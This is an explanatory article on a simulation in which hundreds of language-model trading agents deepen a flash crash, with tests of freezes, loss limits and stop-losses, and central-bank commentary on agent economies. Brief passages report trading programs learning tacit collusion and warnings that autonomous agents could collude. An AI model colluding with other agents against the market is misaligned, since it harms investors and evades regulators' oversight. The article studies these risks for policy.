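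Surveys of the wider financial industry find that many firms use AI agents but few give them broad autonomy. Seers (2026) cites a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance in which 52 percent of finance firms were using AI agents. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) summarises another, published by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in October 2026. Of the firms that answered that survey in full, about 80 percent had agents supporting decisions that people controlled, 46 percent had agents that could act within set limits, and only 2 percent had given an agent broad autonomy. These figures count firms across all kinds of financial business, so they don't measure how much trading the agents do.

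### A simulated market with 800 agents

Mengxiao Wang and Nitesh Saxena simulated a crash in which many such agents own the same share, because no real crash has yet shown what happens in that case. They first measured how three models trade: gpt-5.6-luna ("Luna" below), deepseek-v4-flash ("DeepSeek") and gemini-3.5-flash ("Gemini").

Each model received short descriptions of a market in which an investor owned 300 shares, and had to answer with one order to buy, sell or hold. The price had changed by between −6 and +6 percent in the last five minutes. The investor had either just bought the shares or had lost 3 percent on them. Wang and Saxena collected nine answers from each model for every combination.

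When there was no news, Luna never traded. After a 6 percent fall, DeepSeek sold in eight of nine answers if the investor was already losing money. Gemini bought in up to six of nine answers after some falls if the investor had just bought, but it sold in up to three of nine if the investor was losing money.

Wang and Saxena turned these answers into probabilities and had up to 800 agents trade according to them. The market has one stock, whose true value stays at $100, and runs for an hour in one-second steps. Value traders buy when the price is below $100 and sell when it is above, at a rate of 80 shares a second for every dollar between the price and $100. When prices have been volatile in the last minute, an order moves the price up to five times as far as usual.

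Each agent starts with 300 shares and decides once every 240 seconds, with the agents' turns spread over that period. Wang and Saxena had measured this delay in TradingAgents, a published design in which several AI "analysts" and "managers" confer before a "trader" places an order. An agent that sells places one order for its whole position. Wang and Saxena ran each setting 50 times with different random noise.

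### A 9 percent crash becomes a 17 percent crash

An outside seller enters the market ten minutes into the hour. In one version it sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes. In another it sells 220,000 over five, and the price falls about as far as it did on 6 May 2010. The table gives the average deepest fall with 400 agents in the market.

| Agents' model | 120,000 shares sold | 220,000 shares sold |
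|---|---|---|
| No agents | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Luna | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Gemini | 4.6% | 10.8% |
| DeepSeek | 6.7% | 17.3% |

Luna's agents made no difference because they ignored price changes. DeepSeek's agents nearly doubled the larger crash, and 800 of them deepened it to 23.7 percent. In the runs with 400 DeepSeek agents, they sold two thirds of their investors' shares at least 5 percent below the true value. Those investors ended up 6.9 percent worse off than if they had kept their shares.

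A model that does not react to prices under one set of instructions may react to them under another. When Wang and Saxena told some of Luna's agents that their investor was a momentum trader, someone who follows the recent price trend, those agents began to sell as prices fell. With a mixture of five such investor types, 400 Luna agents deepened the larger crash to 12.7 percent. False news could also set off a crash, because many agents reacted to it in the same way.

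### Slow traders can still sell too fast

An agent that decides every 240 seconds is about 85 million times slower than the fastest firms at Eurex, and a person with a phone could sell sooner. Wang and Saxena attribute the harm to the size and timing of the orders, because the agents sold whole positions within one decision cycle, faster than the value traders could absorb them.

The simulation's own settings explain much of the result. Value traders buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100. If others sell steadily, the price therefore drops until

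discount in dollars = shares sold per second ÷ 80

The seller of 220,000 shares in five minutes sells 733 a second, which gives a discount of $9.17, almost exactly the 9.2 percent in the simulation. Now suppose all 400 agents join in and sell their 120,000 shares evenly over one 240-second cycle. That adds 500 shares a second, or $6.25, for a total fall of about 15.4 percent. Wang and Saxena also tried faster agents, and the same estimate comes close each time:

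| Time between an agent's decisions | Estimated fall | Fall in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 240 seconds | 15.4% | 17.3% |
| 120 seconds | 21.7% | 24.6% |
| 60 seconds | 34.2% | 35.9% |

(The simulated falls may be deeper because the sales bunch together once the price has dropped far enough to trigger them.)

The agents' speed matters only relative to the buyers' speed. Agents that run four times as fast sell the same shares in a quarter of the time to buyers who are no faster than before. Doubling the value traders' demand reduced the crash to 8.6 percent even with 400 DeepSeek agents, and halving it produced a fall of 31.6 percent. The earlier model of delayed correction led to the same conclusion.

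Spreading out the sales also helped. The larger crash shrank from 17.3 to 13.2 percent when each agent sold in two halves over the cycle, and to 11.2 percent when each sold in four quarters. Brokers' programs split large orders for this reason, but an agent with 300 shares to sell has only an ordinary small investor's order. The 400 sales are large only when combined, and no single agent or owner can foresee the combined sale.

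A person could stop one agent in four minutes, but its owner would see only a cautious program selling a losing investment. Treasury dealers were in a similar position in 2014, when each sensibly decided to offer less and together they emptied the order book.

### Safeguards that stop trading, and one that sells

Wang and Saxena tested two safeguards that work without asking the language model. One is an automatic freeze. If the price falls unusually fast within a minute, the agents cannot send new orders for ten minutes. The other is a loss limit, which stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3 percent of a full position. They also tried Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD), the US trading pause based on a five-minute average price. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the deepest falls were:

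| Safeguard | 120,000 shares sold | 220,000 shares sold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Automatic freeze | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Loss limit that stops trading | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| LULD | 6.7% | 12.9% |

Limit up-limit down (LULD) did not help in the smaller shock and helped only partly in the larger one, though it paused trading about twice per run. The agents' sales arrive over several minutes, so the average price falls along with the current price, and the price band set around that average moves down too. The agents' orders also queue during a pause and go through afterwards.

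A stop-loss order made the outcome far worse. It uses the same 3 percent threshold as the loss limit, but it sells the position instead of stopping the agent. In 400 of 450 simulated shocks, the price collapsed by more than half. The first sales pushed other agents past their thresholds, and their sales triggered still more. The forced liquidations in crypto markets in October 2025 worked the same way. The automatic freeze did not help in the larger crash because the stop-loss orders bypassed it. Each investor sets a stop-loss to protect one account, but it gives less protection as more investors use it.

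The success of the freeze is partly built into the model. A frozen agent affects the market no more than an absent one, so a fall that returns to 2.6 or 9.2 percent shows only that the freeze came before the agents had sold much. That is still useful to know, since the freeze might have come too late. But the simulation freezes only the agents, while the value traders keep buying. On 6 May 2010, many of the programs that switched themselves off belonged to firms that supplied liquidity, and their absence left fewer buyers. A freeze helps when it stops sellers, but agents could also be market makers, and stopping those would hurt the market.

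A drawback of the freeze is that it can interrupt trading even without a shock. In an hour with no shock, it stopped 400 Gemini agents, which bought after some falls, 2.4 times on average because their own trading moved the price. Judging by the noise in the simulation, a fall of roughly 0.2 percent within a minute is enough to trigger the freeze. With a looser trigger, it stopped them 1.5 times on average.

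Stopping an agent also leaves its investor holding the share. To test whether this traps investors after genuine bad news, Wang and Saxena lowered the share's true value by 8 percent. Without safeguards, 400 agents pushed the price about 10 percent below the new value, and their investors ended up 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points behind those who kept their shares. With the freeze and loss limit, the price ended close to the new value. But the test covered only a single drop to a known level. An investor whose agent stops during a decline lasting days would have to decide what to do without the agent's help.

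Published designs mostly lack these safeguards. Wang and Saxena examined 15 academic designs and found none that described a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model. None of the seven that had released their code enforced a stop-loss or position limit outside the model. As released, these prototypes cannot send orders to a broker, so whoever connects one to a real account would have to add the limits. US brokers must check orders before they reach an exchange, as Knight Capital should have done. But an order to sell 300 shares that the customer owns would normally pass those checks, and so would 400 such orders from different customers.

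### One share and buyers who never leave

The simulated market is much simpler than a real one. Its value traders know the right price, never run out of money and never withdraw. In 2010 and 2014, the traders who could have corrected prices didn't appear in time, so the simulation leaves out much of what went wrong. If its buyers could withdraw, the same agents might do more damage, and a moderate sale might cause a crash even without any agents.

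The simulated market has only one share, so it leaves out links between markets. Arbitrageurs could pass some of the agents' selling to other markets, as they normally do between the E-mini and SPY, or they could spread the damage. The simulation also leaves out high-frequency traders and people who would switch off an agent when they saw it selling.

The simulated share is also thinly traded. Selling $12 million of it over ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6 percent. If the value traders bought ten times as many shares for each dollar of mispricing, it would take about ten times as many agents to produce the same discount, so a few hundred agents are no threat to the more heavily traded shares of the largest companies.

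The agents' behaviour is based on only nine answers per model for each market condition. To test how much the results depended on those answers, Wang and Saxena redrew the nine at random 30 times. For 400 DeepSeek agents, the larger crash mostly stayed between 15.8 and 18.1 percent, so that result is fairly secure. Gemini's result is not secure, because with 800 agents the share of runs in which the smaller sale caused a fall of at least 5 percent ranged from zero to 100 percent, depending on the draw.

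### How alike are the agents?

In the main runs, every agent used the same model and instructions. Mixing the three models reduced the larger crash from 17.3 to 12.8 percent, mainly because a third of the agents then used Luna and did not sell in response to price. This fits the argument of Johnson and colleagues that variety among traders makes spikes smaller. It also means the result depends on how many investors choose the same few models.

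Other research suggests that using many different models adds less diversity than their number implies. Wang and Saxena cite a prediction-market study in which ten AI forecasters were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones. They also cite a simulation by Ross and colleagues in which more capable models acted more alike. Twelve of the 15 academic designs that Wang and Saxena examined used models from the GPT-4 family.

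A standard formula shows how little numbers help when errors are shared. If *n* forecasters make equally large errors and each pair's errors have a correlation of *r*, their average is as accurate as that of

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent forecasters. For ten to be worth 1.4, *r* must be about 0.68. A thousand forecasters with the same correlation would be worth less than 1.5. (The study may have calculated its figure differently, so this is only an illustration.)

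Hayek's argument relied on people knowing different things, so it poses a problem for the argument when many investors' agents run on the same model and read the same news. A thousand such investors contribute far less knowledge than a thousand who each noticed something different, but they can sell just as much.

### Central banks and the agent economy

Central banks have compared agents with trading programs most directly. Breeden warned that agents could amplify volatility under stress if they respond in similar ways to the same triggers. She asked whether markets need safeguards, comparable to circuit breakers or kill switches, to limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. She also suggested building public policy aims into agents' goals. She did not expect a person to approve every action an agent takes.

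Her colleague Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, had raised the question of AI and financial stability in his speech *Monsters in the deep?* (2024). In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026 he was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). The two statements are compatible because the first was about how AI was being used at the time. The committee still considers the use of agents in the most important financial functions to be limited, Business Quarter reports.

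Collusion would be a different problem from a crash, because it would not cause the sudden fall in prices that triggers a circuit breaker. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji studied it in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. They simulated trading programs that learn by trial and error and are not language models. The programs learned, without communicating, to compete less with one another, which kept their profits high and made prices less informative.

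The Bank is also working with the German central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to build *Project Logos*, a simulated market in which language models manage portfolios (BIS, 2026). Its stated aims include comparing these agents with programs that follow simple rules and finding out what makes the agents' behaviour correlated. Wang and Saxena did not compare their agents with such programs. A one-line program that sells after a 6 percent fall might do as much harm as DeepSeek, in which case the rule would matter more than the language model following it.

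Some AI researchers apply the lesson well beyond finance. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that AI agents that buy, sell and negotiate for people are starting to form their own economy. The researchers expect that, on the present course, this economy will grow without a plan and be closely connected to the human one, so a failure like a flash crash could spread between them. They would rather design the agents' markets in advance and control how much passes between the two economies.

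*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), also led by Tomašev, starts from the possibility that very general abilities will first appear in large groups of specialised agents rather than in a single system. Testing each agent separately would then miss what the group can do. The paper proposes, among other measures, tiered circuit breakers for markets in which agents deal with one another. The Bank of England raised a similar concern in its November 2026 *Financial Stability Report*, noting that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both single agents and the interactions between them.

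### What a stock market has that other agent systems lack

Circuit breakers worked for the E-mini in a market with unusual advantages. Everyone could see one price. The exchange had a record of every trade and the account behind it. Officials could cancel the worst share trades afterwards, and rules now allow all US exchanges to halt together. Other systems of agents have only some of these features:

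| | US share trading | Crypto trading | Shopping and payments | Software development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One public price | Yes | Nearly, in calm markets | No | No |
| Shared record | Investigators can assemble one | Yes, for transfers on a blockchain | Split between banks, sellers and AI firms | Within each project |
| Reversal | Exchanges can cancel trades | Transfers are final | Refunds, but liability for agents is unsettled | Old code can be restored, but not always its effects |
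| Common halt | Yes | No | No | No |

The price matters most, because a circuit breaker can measure it and anyone who corrects an error in it can profit. If 400 coding agents copy the same mistake into different programs, no price falls by 7 percent to trigger a circuit breaker, and nobody can make money by buying the faulty code. Someone has to find the mistake and repair each copy. The correction that Hayek relied on needs a market, but errors can spread without one. Wang and Saxena give an example from law, where lawyers who trust an invented citation repeat it in good faith.

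According to Business Quarter, the Financial Policy Committee worries that agents could move customers' bank deposits faster and leave banks and regulators less time to respond, even if every agent does what its owner intended. When agents sell a share, its price drops until somebody wants it, but withdrawals don't make a pound in the troubled bank cheaper for the next depositor, so no bargain attracts money back. Stopping such a run might require a central bank or deposit insurance, as it has with runs by people.

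The lack of a common price also has an advantage. DeepSeek's agents reacted to one another only through the price of the share they all held. Agents that book holidays from different sellers have no common price, so one agent's purchase is less likely to set off hundreds of others. They could still fail together if they use the same faulty model, but their failures would not amplify one another in the same way.

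Records are a more practical obstacle. Investigators of the 2010 crash took almost five months, even though they could work out which accounts had traded and when. With agents, they would also have to find out which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what it was allowed to do. Business Quarter lists these among the things financial institutions will need to establish. Breeden regards consent, disputes and liability as the biggest open issues in shopping and payments. Nobody can quickly decide which purchases to undo until it is settled who pays for mistaken ones.

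Someone would also need the power to halt trading. An exchange can stop its own market, but agents that deal directly with one another across many companies have no exchange. The few AI companies whose models the agents use may come closest to having this power. During a crash, such a company could stop trading agents in several markets at once by refusing their requests, but it could not easily tell which agents were about to sell and which to buy.
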